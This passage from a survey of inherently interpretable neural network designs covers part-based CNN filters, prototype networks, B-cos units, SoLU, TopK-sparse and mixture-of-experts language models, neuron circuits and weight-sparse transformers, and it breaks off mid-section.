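CAM leaves the filters as they are, so a single filter in a cat classifier may still respond to both heads and legs. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) added a loss that pushes each filter in the top layers towards one part of one kind of object, without anyone having to label the parts.

The loss compares a filter's map with a set of templates. For an n×n map there are n² positive templates, each with its peak at a different position, and one negative template for images that don't contain the part. The value of a positive template at distance d from its peak, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, is

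τ × max(1 − βd/n, −1)

where τ is a small constant and β is about 4. The negative template is −τ everywhere. The match between a map and a template is the sum of their products, position by position.

Without τ, the template that peaks in the centre of a 3×3 map is 1 in the centre, −0.33 beside it and −1 in the corners. A map with a single activation of 3 in the centre scores 3. If the filter also responds with 3 in one corner, the score falls to 0. On a 14×14 map, the template is positive up to three steps from the peak, so activations near the peak also raise the score.

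These scores determine how likely each map is under each template. The filter's loss is the negative mutual information between maps and templates, where mutual information measures how much a map reveals about the template it belongs to. Zhang and colleagues show that minimising this loss reduces uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's category and about where in the image the part is. The first uncertainty stays high if a filter responds to both cats and dogs, and the second stays high if it responds to both a cat's head and its legs.

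Another change, to the architecture, adds a mask after each altered filter. The mask multiplies the filter's map by the template centred on the map's strongest activation and sets negative results to zero. This removes activations far from the peak, both during training and afterwards.

To see whether the filters had learned parts, the researchers took each filter's strongest 0.5% of activations and checked whether the corresponding image regions overlapped with parts that people had outlined. A filter's part score is the share of images in which it matched its best part. These are the results for networks that each learned to recognise one kind of animal:

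| Network | Part score, ordinary | Part score, altered | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.35 | 0.65 | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| VGG-M | 0.36 | 0.71 | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| VGG-S | 0.26 | 0.39 | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 98.7% | 95.4% |

The part scores improved a lot, but VGG-16's error rate more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%. When one network had to tell six animals apart, however, the altered versions were more accurate. VGG-M's accuracy, for example, rose from 81.9% to 88.0% with one of the two losses the researchers tried. They suggest that clear filters early in training make later learning easier. The altered networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which may account for some of the gain.

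The part scores also need caution. In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, a longer account of the method, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain that they evaluated each filter after applying the mask. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the mask deleting stray activations rather than from the filter learning a cleaner pattern. They also note that a filter's "part" may have no name, since it can cover a piece of one part or the join between two. Most of the filters they looked at responded to the animals' heads.

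The method assumes that each image contains one object and that different categories have no parts in common, so a dog's eye and a cat's eye need separate filters. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to filters that represent image regions as well as parts, again without part labels.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out residual networks such as ResNet. Their skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so one feature map can contain the patterns of several filters. This seriously limits the method, because every layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream in the same way. A designer could apply the loss to the MLP neurons of a vision transformer, since each has one activation per patch and the patches form a grid, but the loss would still not constrain the residual stream.

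Other researchers have brought part-based networks to transformers, but had to change the assumptions about parts. Earlier methods that discovered parts while learning to classify required them to be small and compact. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024) relaxed this requirement in *PDiscoFormer* by starting from DINOv2, a vision transformer already trained on unlabelled images. Their network was better at both finding parts and classifying on birds, flowers and a set of everyday objects and animals. It also beat an older part-discovery method, PDiscoNet, that they had rebuilt on a transformer, so the improvement didn't come only from using a stronger network. A transformer with good pretrained features did better without the compactness assumption that had helped convolutional networks.

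### Comparing images with prototypes

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that uses examples to explain its predictions. It compares parts of a new photograph with prototypes, which are patches from its training images, and bases its prediction only on how similar they are. The matching prototypes explain why a bird's head suggested a particular species, rather than only showing that the network relied on the head.

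ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a photograph into a 7×7 grid with a vector z at each position. Each prototype p is a vector of the same length. The similarity between them is

log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network keeps each prototype's best match anywhere in the photograph. A linear layer then combines these similarities into a score for each species.

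In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for similarity to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 for similarity to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. At the start of training, the linear layer gives each prototype a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With only these two prototypes, the scores would be:

clay-coloured sparrow: 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23
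Brewer's sparrow: 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53

The full network has ten prototypes for each of 200 species.

Training has three stages. First, the convolutional layers and the prototypes learn together. Besides the usual classification loss, one term pulls some part of each image towards a prototype of the correct species, and another pushes all its parts away from the prototypes of other species. Then each prototype, until now only a list of numbers, moves to the nearest vector that the network has computed for a training image of the same species, which gives it a picture. Finally, training adjusts only the linear layer's weights. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks, and say that several ProtoPNets together can match some of the best deep models.

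*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype-based networks, lists three reasons people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two but not the third, because the network measures similarity between its own vectors, which can differ from the similarity a person sees between pictures.

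Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a ProtoPNet can rate image patches as similar when a person would not. They trained ProtoPNets on three convolutional networks and chose photographs in which a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the head. Then they added noise to the relevant patches, changing no pixel by more than 3% of its range. The photographs looked the same to a person, and the network still classified the species correctly, but it now rated the head prototype as most similar to the bird's stomach.

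Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment used JPEG compression instead of deliberately crafted noise, which arguably makes almost any neural network fail. They heavily compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the photographs came from different sources. The networks learned to use the traces of compression as a clue to the species. When the researchers replaced a compressed test image with the original, the similarity scores fell sharply, although the two pictures looked almost identical. The explanation would still have shown one bird's head beside another, with no sign that compression mattered.

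The arithmetic in a ProtoPNet explanation is faithful, but the pictures aren't enough to tell what the network is comparing. A doctor looking at an unfamiliar kind of scan would find it harder to notice a misleading picture than someone looking at a bird would. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images makes the similarities more robust but somewhat reduces accuracy.

Prototypes added to a vision transformer also fail to concentrate on individual parts, a problem *ProtoPFormer* (2022) calls "prototype distraction". Attention probably contributes to this, because after several layers a patch of background can carry information about the bird, so a prototype may match it closely. A picture of that patch would then not reliably show what the prototype had matched.

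*ProtoPFormer* uses global prototypes to represent the whole object and local prototypes to represent its parts, and combines their predictions. This was more accurate than using either kind alone. Adding more prototypes generally helped too, but many of the extra ones resembled each other, which makes an explanation longer without making it more informative.

In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024), Ma, Donnelly and colleagues changed the prototypes' shape. Each prototype in their network, ProtoViT, consists of several small parts that can move relative to each other, and the number of parts can vary. A prototype of a wing can then match both a folded wing and a spread one, which would be difficult with a rigid patch. They report that ProtoViT is generally more accurate than earlier prototype networks, and that its prototypes are consistent.

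The prototype method carried over to transformers only after researchers redesigned the prototypes, and each new network still has to learn its own set.

### Units that reward alignment

B-cos networks don't need maps, parts or prototypes, because the change is to the basic unit of the network. An ordinary unit with weights w and input x computes the dot product, w·x. If w has length 1, this equals ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x. As Gao and colleagues set out, a B-cos unit raises the cosine to a power B and keeps its sign:

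B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ × |cos θ|^B × sign(cos θ)

When B is 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. Suppose w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4). Then x has length 5, and the cosine of the angle between x and w is 0.6. The output is 3 with B = 1, 1.8 with B = 2, and 0.65 with B = 4. If x were (5, 0), pointing the same way as w, the output would be 5 for any B. A larger B therefore reduces the output more when x and w are poorly aligned. The output can never exceed the length of the input, and equals it only when w and x are aligned. To produce a high score for the correct class, training has to align the weights with patterns that occur in images of that class.

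The unit is nonlinear when B is greater than 1, but its formula has a convenient second form:

B-cos(x; w) = (|cos θ|^(B−1) × w) · x

This is a dot product between x and a rescaled copy of w, with a scale that depends on x. In the example with B = 2, the rescaled weights are (0.6, 0), and 0.6 × 3 gives 1.8. A layer of such units multiplies its input by a matrix W₁(x). The next layer multiplies the result by another matrix, and so on, so the whole network computes

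y = W(x)x, where W(x) = W_L(x) … W₂(x) W₁(x)

For any one photograph, the network is equivalent to a single table of weights. The row for "robin" has one weight for each pixel value. Multiplying each weight by its pixel value gives contributions that add up exactly to the "robin" score.

An ordinary ReLU network without offsets also reduces exactly to y = W(x)x, since a ReLU multiplies each value by either 1 or 0, but its weights usually look like noise. B-cos adds pressure towards alignment, which should make the weights resemble what the network has recognised. Gao and colleagues name reduced expressivity and less efficient training as the main drawbacks of the broader group of designs that includes B-cos. The formula suggests that one source of difficulty is a shrinking signal. With B = 2 and a cosine of 0.6, every layer shrinks the signal to 60% of what a linear unit would pass on, and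 ten such layers would leave 0.6%. A deep network would need some form of rescaling.

Attention fits this scheme well. An attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors, with weights that depend on the input. For a given image those weights are fixed, so the layer is a matrix W(x) acting on x. The obstacles in a vision transformer are constants that contribute to the score but come from no pixel. These are the offsets, the learned shifts in normalisation layers, the starting value of the class token and the vectors that mark each patch's position. A designer who wants the pixels to account for the whole score has to remove these constants or introduce them in another way. For example, the network can pool the patch tokens instead of using a class token, and position can affect the attention weights without adding anything to the tokens. The designer also has to replace the ordinary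 linear layers with B-cos units. As with the B-cos language models, a developer can make these changes to a trained network and then fine-tune it.

The single linear map can still mislead. In the example with B = 2, the input (3, 4) gives an output of 1.8. The explanation attributes all of this to the first pixel and nothing to the second, whose weight is 0. But changing the second pixel from 4 to 0 raises the output to 3, because that pixel affects the scale of the weights. The list of contributions omits this effect. This explanation would fail the standard from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, since it predicts no change when the output changes by 1.2. In a transformer the omission could be larger, because W(x) treats the attention weights as fixed, and determining which patches to attend to is a large part of what the network does.

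Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, make a related objection. They think that a network should compute its explanation first and then use it directly to make the prediction. B-cos networks don't do this, because the linear map appears only when someone multiplies all the layers together afterwards. In the alternative they propose, PiNets, a neural network looks at the image and produces one coefficient for each pixel. The last step multiplies the coefficients by the pixels and adds up the results:

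y = a + Σ π(x) × x

On image classification, PiNets picked out the relevant pixels about as well as Grad-CAM, without losing accuracy. But the coefficients π(x) still come from an ordinary, opaque network. Lobet and Chiaromonte discuss a photograph of a cat beside a litter box. A PiNet could put all its weight on the cat's pixels even if the litter box determined those weights. They therefore treat robustness to context as a separate property to test, by keeping only the pixels highlighted in the explanation and checking whether the network explains the new image in the same way.

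## Making few neurons active at a time

Limiting how many neurons are active at once doesn't require a grid of pixels or patches, so it suits language models as well as image networks. Researchers usually apply the limit to a transformer's MLP layers, which have a privileged basis. It discourages superposition, which spreads features over many neurons. If only eight neurons can be active for each token, a feature that uses five leaves little room for others.

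### Letting strong neurons suppress weak ones

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is roughly x × sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own value. To make a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which divides a total of 1 among all the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

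The exponentials give the largest values most of the total. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0), so the weak activations nearly vanish and the strong ones are halved. A feature with a neuron to itself keeps nearly all its strength, since (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the network spreads that feature over two neurons, as (2.8, 2.8, 0, 0), the output is about (1.3, 1.3, 0, 0), a vector half as long. This creates pressure during training to give features their own neurons.

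Three of the researchers then judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages in which it was highly active, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%.

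In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. A nine-point gap between two groups of 60 could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent subtler ideas, which take longer than two minutes to recognise, but SoLU may also work less well at that size.

### How LayerNorm lets superposition back in

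On its own, SoLU made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The researchers fixed this by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. In its basic form, LayerNorm subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each number, then divides by the standard deviation. Each SoLU model then performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. The models in the blinded test had the extra LayerNorm, but the judges saw the activations from before it was applied.

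The trouble is that LayerNorm undoes much of the suppression:

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the first list is about seven times as long as the second, but LayerNorm rescales both to a length of 2. A researcher looking at the SoLU activations will notice the 3.8 and probably ignore the 0.37s, but the next layer receives both signals at the same strength. The network can therefore keep features in superposition if their activations are small and no neuron is strongly active at the same time.

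The softmax's denominator turns out to have no effect on what the model does. It divides the whole list by one number, and LayerNorm removes any such scaling, so

LN(x × softmax(x)) = LN(x × exp(x))

A model trained with x × exp(x) instead of SoLU would give the same outputs. That function still exaggerates large activations, which may be why the neurons became more readable. The extra LayerNorm seems to have helped too, because a 16-layer model with it but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

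One of the researchers checked for hidden features in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal, covered only one neuron and was not blind, but the result is what one would expect if superposition were getting through LayerNorm.

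Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand neurons in the first MLP layer, where they had made almost no progress before. For instance, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. But they later lost confidence in their test, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active, and SoLU encourages this pattern.

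### Keeping only the strongest neurons

*Sparse Transformer* describes a stricter limit, which sets weak activations to exactly zero so that no later step can rescale them. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out × TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK keeps the K largest activations and replaces the rest with zero. If K is 2, for example, (3, 0.5, 2, 1) becomes (3, 0, 2, 0). Each neuron has a row of V_in, which determines what it responds to, and a column of V_out, which is the vector it adds to the residual stream. The layer's output is therefore an exact sum of at most K known vectors.

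The researchers trained 35 small models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. Every model had five layers and a residual stream with 256 dimensions. They tried seven widths, from 1 to 64 times the size of the residual stream, and set K to 8, 16, 32 or 64 or left it unlimited. A simple formula fits the resulting losses well:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

For the loss to stay constant, the width multiplier M has to be proportional to K^−0.4. Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore requires a layer about 8^0.4 = 2.3 times as wide.

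Most of the experiments used the model with M = 32 and K = 8, which has 8,192 neurons per layer. An ordinary dense model reached the same loss with 1,024. The sparse model has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight, so even if it skips the zeros after that, its MLP layers need about four times as many multiplications as the dense model's. Widening the layers further left more neurons unused. At M = 64 and K = 8, almost 23% of neurons practically never fired, compared with 3.5% at M = 32.

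The neurons were much easier to describe than those of the dense models. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the passages that activated the neuron most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new passages. Random guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
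| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Since the dense model of equal width scored only 0.667, most of the improvement comes from the limit on active neurons. This test is also better than the one for SoLU, because the new passages included weaker activations. But a neuron's rare second meaning could easily be absent from its ten active passages. Bricken and colleagues found neurons with unrelated meanings even when only one could be active at a time, so TopK probably hasn't eliminated such neurons here.

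### Circuits of a dozen neurons

Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model assigns a probability of 98% to "eat". The researchers found eleven neurons that preserved about 95% of this probability when they set all other MLP neurons to zero. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", some respond to hunger or a named character, and some promote verbs such as "eat". When the researchers made the hunger neuron strongly negative, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs like "spin" became more likely.

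They repeated the search for 15 more prompts. For all but one of the 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons preserved 95% of the probability, and the median size of these circuits was 12 neurons. However, a circuit may not be the only one that can produce a prediction. For a prompt about someone brushing her hair and looking in the mirror, three neurons alone could produce "mirror". Setting those three to zero in the full model left 90% of the probability, so other neurons could also produce the word.

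The circuits also leave out attention, which the TopK gate doesn't change. The neurons are readable, but superposition remains in the residual stream. All 8,192 neurons in a layer write to the same 256 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap.

### Using the sparse model to test other methods

Because the sparse model's neurons are known, researchers can check whether post hoc tools find them. *Sparse Transformer* trained two tools on the third of the five MLP layers: a sparse autoencoder for the layer's output, and a transcoder, which learned to predict that output from the layer's input. Like the layer itself, both had 8,192 units with eight active at a time.

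For each real neuron, the researchers found the tool's most similar output vector and measured the cosine similarity between the two. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder still scored higher when they changed the number of active units or how they chose them. They think the transcoder does better because it also has to learn when each direction should appear, which makes it harder to rely on directions that the layer doesn't use.

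Even the transcoder did not do very well. Its cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, although the case was unusually favourable because the layer really was a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list. This is some reason to build readable neurons into a model rather than look for them later.

In a reverse experiment, the researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense neurons, but each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the corresponding sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled neurons.

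This is a good demonstration of how compression can produce polysemantic neurons. But the dense layer learned only to copy another layer, so we can't infer from the figure of 150 how many features a neuron has in an ordinary language model. The sparse model is also tiny, and children's stories don't require much abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

### Replacing activations with entries from a codebook

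A designer can also limit the vectors that part of a network can output, instead of limiting the neurons. *Codebook Features* (2023) describes a layer that replaces its activations with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list, the codebook. Suppose the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the layer can use only one at a time. An activation of (0.9, 0.2) then becomes (1, 0). The rest of the network never receives the original numbers, so a small leftover like the 0.2 can't carry hidden information. According to Gao and colleagues, training combines the usual language-model loss with a penalty for replacing activations inaccurately.

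In a transformer, the codebooks can go after the MLP layers or the attention heads, with a separate codebook for each head. They can therefore make attention more readable, which TopK on the MLP neurons cannot do. The replacement happens before the result enters the residual stream, so the stream stays continuous. In principle, the method works on any neural network.

A limited codebook still allows a huge number of outputs. Using eight of 1,000 vectors at a time gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations, so people can hope to understand the individual vectors but not every combination. Each vector could also have several meanings. Gao and colleagues report that researchers have tested codebooks only on fairly small language models and a few tasks.

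### Experts as a cheap source of width

The Sparse Transformer takes a lot of compute because it is wide. A mixture-of-experts model can be wide without running all its neurons, because a component called the router selects only a few of the sub-networks, or experts, for each token. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that such a layer is equivalent to one wide MLP in which most neurons are zero. In their chess experiments, for example, a layer had eight experts with 2,048 neurons each and used two experts per token, so it was equivalent to a layer of 16,384 neurons but ran only 4,096 of them for each token.

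Within the selected experts, however, nearly all the neurons are usually active. Yang and colleagues' design, MoE-X, replaces GeLU with ReLU, which reduced the number of active neurons from about 4,091 to about 166. It also changes the router to favor the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Counting the active neurons would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number from the average and spread of each expert's weights.

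To measure readability, the researchers trained models to predict the next character in records of chess games. Nobody told the models the rules, but a researcher can always work out where the pieces are and check whether neurons represent this. One score, coverage, takes each property of the board, finds the neuron that predicts it best and averages the results. The other measures how well the neurons can be used to reconstruct the whole board. Some of the results were:

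| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GeLU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| MONET (better of two versions) | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture-of-experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X did best, but an ordinary mixture-of-experts model had almost the same coverage. The comparison also favours these two models because they had four times as many neurons in total as the dense ones, so they had more chances to contain a good match for each property. All the models used the same number of parameters per token.

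SoLU did worse than the ordinary dense model on the chess test, although it had done well in the blinded test. A neuron might follow a simple rule unrelated to the position of the pieces, and it would get no credit on the chess test. So an alteration that passes one test of readability may fail another, and Yang and colleagues are right to call for a re-evaluation of earlier designs.

On ordinary text, MoE-X predicted words better than GPT-2 and about as well as a standard mixture-of-experts model. A language model could describe the neurons of the smaller MoE-X about as accurately as the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and it could describe the neurons of the larger MoE-X more accurately than those features.

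MONET uses hundreds of thousands of tiny experts in each layer, in the hope that each will handle one feature. To save parameters, it builds the experts by combining parts from shorter lists. Two lists of 512 parts, for instance, give 262,144 combinations. Yang and colleagues suspect that MONET did badly on chess because this shortcut stops the experts' scores from being independent.

To see why, suppose each expert's score is the sum of the scores of its two parts, and experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) both score 7. The scores of (1, 2) and (2, 1) must then add up to 14, so at least one of them scores 7 or more. The router therefore can't choose (1, 1) and (2, 2) without scoring another expert at least as high, even if that expert isn't needed.

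### Experts with a single neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduces each expert to one neuron and removes its nonlinearity. The router selects eight neurons, and the layer computes

y = Σ gᵢ × (aᵢ · x) × bᵢ

where gᵢ is the router's weight for neuron i, aᵢ is the vector it compares with the input, and bᵢ is the vector it adds to the output. (The full layer adds up several such groups of eight.) Once the router has made its choice, everything else in the layer is ordinary linear algebra. The neurons still have a privileged basis, because the router selects them one at a time.

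Schug compared this design with dense and mixture-of-experts layers in models of up to 4 billion parameters, all trained with the same amount of computation, and found its performance competitive at every budget. But current hardware is much better at dense computation, so equal computation doesn't mean equal training time. Adding a ReLU to the design made its predictions worse.

To study readability, Schug trained a four-layer model on TinyStories and compared the sets of neurons that the router selected for different words. The router often selected similar sets for different names, or for "dog" and other animals. For "wore", though, even the words with the most similar sets had no obvious connection.

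Schug also tested whether these choices affect the model's answers. Each test paired a prompt such as "The turtle was", which the training stories often completed with "slow", with a similar prompt about something else. When the model processed the first prompt using the router's choices from the second, its prediction moved towards the second prompt's answer, but only moderately. The effect was larger when Schug changed the choices at the noun than at "was", so the model seems to retrieve some facts when it reads the noun.

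These results show that groups of neurons have recognisable roles, but Schug did not measure whether each neuron has one meaning. The router uses the same kind of shortcut as MONET's, so it may have the same difficulty choosing neurons independently.

### Are ordinary mixture-of-experts models more readable?

Developers already build many of their largest language models as mixtures of experts for efficiency. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicted that such models would have less superposition, and there is now some evidence for this. If using experts also makes neurons more readable, some of the benefits of deep explanation may come without anyone designing for them.

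Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared 12 language models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code. For each concept, they chose the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it. They then trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from those neurons alone. If one neuron works almost as well as 64, the concept probably has a neuron of its own.

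The mixture-of-experts models did better than dense models, and their advantage was largest with a single neuron. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion. Models that ran a smaller fraction of their experts tended to do better. For example, Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%.

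The method probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers tested every expert in every layer and kept the best one for each concept, so a model with more experts had more chances to succeed. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. If the router has already removed most of the confusing cases, the neuron has an easier task. A neuron that detects one concept perfectly can also respond to something the test doesn't include.

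*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) used the same kind of test for features such as a casual writing style, and mixture-of-experts models again did better. On another measure, of how cleanly models separate such features, mixture-of-experts models did better than dense models from the same family, but Mixtral did worse than a Llama model of similar active size.

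Even in very simple models, experts don't always specialise. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes 100 small networks with ten experts each. Of these 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature separately from the others, 387 represented one, and the rest represented two or three.

Describing whole experts may be more practical than describing single neurons. Herbst and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence description of each expert in 14 layers from three models. Using only the description, another model could usually tell which passages had strongly activated the expert. The experts tended to specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in broad subjects like biology.

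The researchers then wrote new test sentences for 30 of the OLMoE experts, based on their descriptions. An expert for common phrases, for example, should help predict "room" after "the elephant in the". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. This supports the descriptions, although one sentence can't cover everything that an expert with hundreds or thousands of neurons does.

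### Reading the neurons of unmodified models

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption behind all these designs, that the neurons of an ordinary dense model are a poor place to look for explanations. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an unmodified model, chooses between singular and plural verbs in sentences like "The athlete that the managers like...". About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce its preference almost perfectly when every other MLP neuron was set to its average value. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

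Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons for two reasons. First, the comparisons often used the MLP layer's output to the residual stream, which mixes the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations, which have a privileged basis, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the usual way of estimating each neuron's importance was noisy. Arora and colleagues instead treated the model as linear around each input by holding the attention weights and the multipliers in its activation functions fixed. They used this approximation only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

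They also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons, selected 23 with especially clear descriptions, and sorted these into six groups. One group represented Texas, and suppressing it made the model name the capital of a different state. Suppressing another group, which represented the general idea of a state, did not change the top answer. In a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron changed most of the answers from the capital to the state.

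Researchers can trace some behaviours to a small circuit of neurons without changing the model, but each of those neurons may have more than one meaning. A neuron that matters for verb agreement may do something unrelated in other sentences, and studying the verb agreement circuit would not reveal this. Anyone who wants to know everything a neuron does still has good reason to prefer the Sparse Transformer's more readable neurons.

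Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits still have too many neurons for a person to understand easily. The Sparse Transformer's circuits of about 12 neurons are far smaller, but they come from a tiny model completing children's stories. *Sparse Transformer* reports circuits only for the sparse model, so it isn't clear how much smaller they are than the circuits of a dense model with the same loss.

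## Removing most of a network's connections

Limiting the number of active neurons still leaves superposition in the residual stream. A developer can reduce it there by setting most of the network's weights to zero. A neuron with few connections can use only a few of the stream's coordinates, or channels, which makes it harder for the network to spread one feature over many channels.

A limit on connections also gives the residual stream a privileged basis. A neuron that reads the stream with the weights (1, 0) needs one connection. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the neuron needs the weights (0.71, 0.71) to compute the same output, which takes two connections. Nearly every rotation would turn zeros into nonzero weights and exceed the limit.

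### Training with one weight in a thousand

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models under such a limit. (Leo Gao led this work, and a different Gao led the survey of interpretable language models.) After every training update, they keep the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two weights, for example, the matrix on the left becomes the one on the right:

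| Before | | After | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |

A removed weight can return because the optimiser keeps computing updates for all the weights. If the next update changes the top-right weight from 0 to −0.8 and doesn't change the others, that weight replaces the −0.7 among the weights kept.

Training starts with a dense model and steadily lowers the limit on nonzero weights over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The limit also covers the token embeddings and the offsets. A mild limit on activations allows about a quarter of them to be nonzero at each point in the network.

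Two smaller changes support the main one. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which would turn a channel's zero into another number, so the models use a version that only rescales. The models also have a dense table of which token tends to follow which. The table is easy to understand, and with it the few remaining weights don't have to store common pairs.

Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 channels. They were trained on Python code written by versions of GPT-4, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

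### Searching for the smallest circuit

The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because `.add` should follow a set and `+=` should follow a string.

They then searched each model for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The circuit's nodes are single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single channels through which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

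The search leaves the model's weights alone and learns a number τ for each node. A node stays in the circuit if its τ is positive. Otherwise its activation is frozen at its average over the training text. The search minimises

task loss + k × number of nodes kept

where k sets the price of a node. (The jump from "out" to "in" has no useful gradient, so the search substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.) Gao and colleagues then took the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.

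Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same loss. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average across the tasks. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the model did depend on them.

Setting more weights to zero gave smaller circuits but a worse model. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the model better. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons, so each has half as many connections on average. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

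The figure of 16 is based on counting edges, which favours sparse models. If ten nodes feed another ten, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one might have a dozen. A reader would have to understand the same 20 nodes in either case.

### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works as follows:

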